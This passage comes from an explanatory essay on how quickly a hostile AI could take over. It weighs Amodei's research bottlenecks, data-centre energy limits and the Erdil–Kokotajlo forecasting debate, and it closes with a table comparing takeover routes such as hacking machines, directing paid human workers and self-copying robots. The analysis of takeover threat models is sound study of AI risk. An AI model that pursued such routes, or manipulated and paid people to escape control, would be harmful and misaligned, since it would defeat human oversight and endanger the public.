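The first of these is the acting time *A* in the formula *T* = *C*/*s* + *A*. Amodei expects *A* to shrink gradually. For example, an AI might invent a way to replace experiments on live animals with tests in a dish, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator sooner.

His best evidence comes from biology, where he used to work. He thinks more talented researchers could make the most important discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or patience. Many of these discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

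If this is right, Kelly exaggerated how much of science consists of waiting. But a ten-year project sped up tenfold would still take a year, far too long for a takeover within a week.

The fourth limit works differently for a hostile AI. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect the law and wouldn't harm people to get results faster, and he treats misbehaving AI as a separate subject. A hostile AI could skip a clinical trial, but it would find it harder to build a power line without a permit because people would see the construction.

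Readers disagreed about whether Amodei overestimated or underestimated the speed of progress. The economics blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) agreed with much of his essay but expected slower progress, because human failings, institutions and laws would get in the way more than he allowed. A reply in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks.

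The reply is partly right, but a takeover within days doesn't become likely just because each bottleneck might have a way around it. The AI would need a single route that avoids all the bottlenecks, and it would have to find that route without a long series of experiments.

### Fast software and slow power lines

By late 2026 AI was advancing unevenly, roughly as Forethought had predicted. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the mathematician Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Binder noted that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code.

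Construction was moving more slowly than AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA) observed in 2026 that AI was increasingly outpacing the physical, social and economic systems it depends on. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reported that five technology companies expected to raise their capital spending by 75 percent in 2026, from more than 400 billion dollars the year before. Yet the agency projected that data centres would only about double their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. Its *World Energy Outlook* that November gave a similar figure, roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

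Money doesn't remove the delays quickly. The *World Energy Outlook* attributes them to slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counted 93 large AI sites in the IEA's figures, with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and called power grids the real bottleneck. Some developers planned to avoid the grid by burning gas on site, but gas turbines also became scarce because orders rose by 70 percent in 2025. Satellite images showed that only about a fifth of these projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* also lists transformers and official approvals as bottlenecks.

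Data centres built specifically for AI have already grown as fast as Forethought's self-copying robots. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled in less than a year. But these sites are still a small part of the economy, and they grow by buying turbines, chips and labour from the rest of it. When they grew large enough to strain their suppliers, shortages followed. Hanson made the same point about projects that get most of their improvements from outside. To keep doubling every year, the AI industry would have to speed up its suppliers too.

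Even so, AI thinking need not slow down to match. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. A fixed supply of electricity can therefore support much more thinking each year, although people use much of the saving for harder tasks. These efficiency gains do little to shorten a builder's wait for an electrical transformer.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo on the next three years

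On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The main question was how fast AI could improve using the chips it already has. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave over 50 percent.

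Both were thinking of a feedback loop in software alone. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains, the loop sustains itself if doubling the research effort at least doubles the quality of the software. Studies of past research suggest that it probably does, but they don't rule out a smaller improvement.

Small differences in how the doubling time changes have a large effect. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, then take 27 months if each takes 80 percent as long as the one before, five years if they all take six months, and more than 16 years if each takes 25 percent longer than the one before.

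Erdil didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that the loop would continue through many such doublings. His median forecast for full automation was 2040, though he had once been much more sceptical. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes him as having expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy. For 2027 he predicted that AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. If the second prediction is right, robots are still a long way from building more robots without help.

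Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would become fully automated in 2027. He expected progress to speed up sharply afterwards, and he expected AIs to overcome weaknesses fairly quickly, such as needing large amounts of data to learn. He thought hostile or unreliable AIs would probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slowed down substantially.

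Others were closer to Kokotajlo. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026) defends a forecast of superintelligence by 2030, although Patel had long argued that AI's inability to learn on the job makes it less productive. Christiano, who in 2018 had expected economic growth to give years of warning, now gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026) reports Christiano's view that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be too capable for people to control. If such an AI arrived within a year, it would come before world output had doubled over four years, which is closer to Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction than to Christiano's.

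These forecasts are mainly about thinking and don't depend on nanotechnology. Zhang, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from recursive self-improvement?"), describes another of Patel's discussions, in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to surpass the best human experts within three or four years at all mental work that people can do on a computer. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said that if an intelligence explosion hasn't happened by 2036, the most likely reason is a gap between simulation and reality. He thought AI might do brilliantly on every test and still have little effect on the real world.

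Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that a 20 percent chance is already high enough to need a serious plan. That seems right, even if every AI they describe has to rely on people to do physical work.

### Comparing the routes

An AI could combine several ways of acting. It could start by persuading or paying people, use them to build robots, and later develop nanotechnology in laboratories it already controlled. Nanotechnology would then come after the AI had won, and the early stages would take months or years. The routes that could be faster either depend on machines that people control or require something nobody has built.

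| Route | Speed | Dependence on people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking existing machines | Minutes to days once the AI has access | High, since people maintain the machines | Current models are skilled enough to worry governments |
| Directing human workers | Tenfold output within a few years | Complete | People already follow instructions from software; the tenfold gain is an estimate |
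| Expanding existing industry | AI data centres tripled in 18 months; all data centres may double their electricity use in five years | High | Measured growth, with shortages of grid connections and equipment |
| Robots that build robots | About a year per doubling | Low once everything is automatic | Estimates from industrial data; no complete system exists |
| Biological machines | One to three days per doubling for fruit flies | High during development, then uncertain | Living things copy themselves; nobody has built the robots |
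| Molecular manufacturing | 17 minutes to half a day per copy in published designs | High for the first device, then low | Calculations and simulations; no assembler exists |
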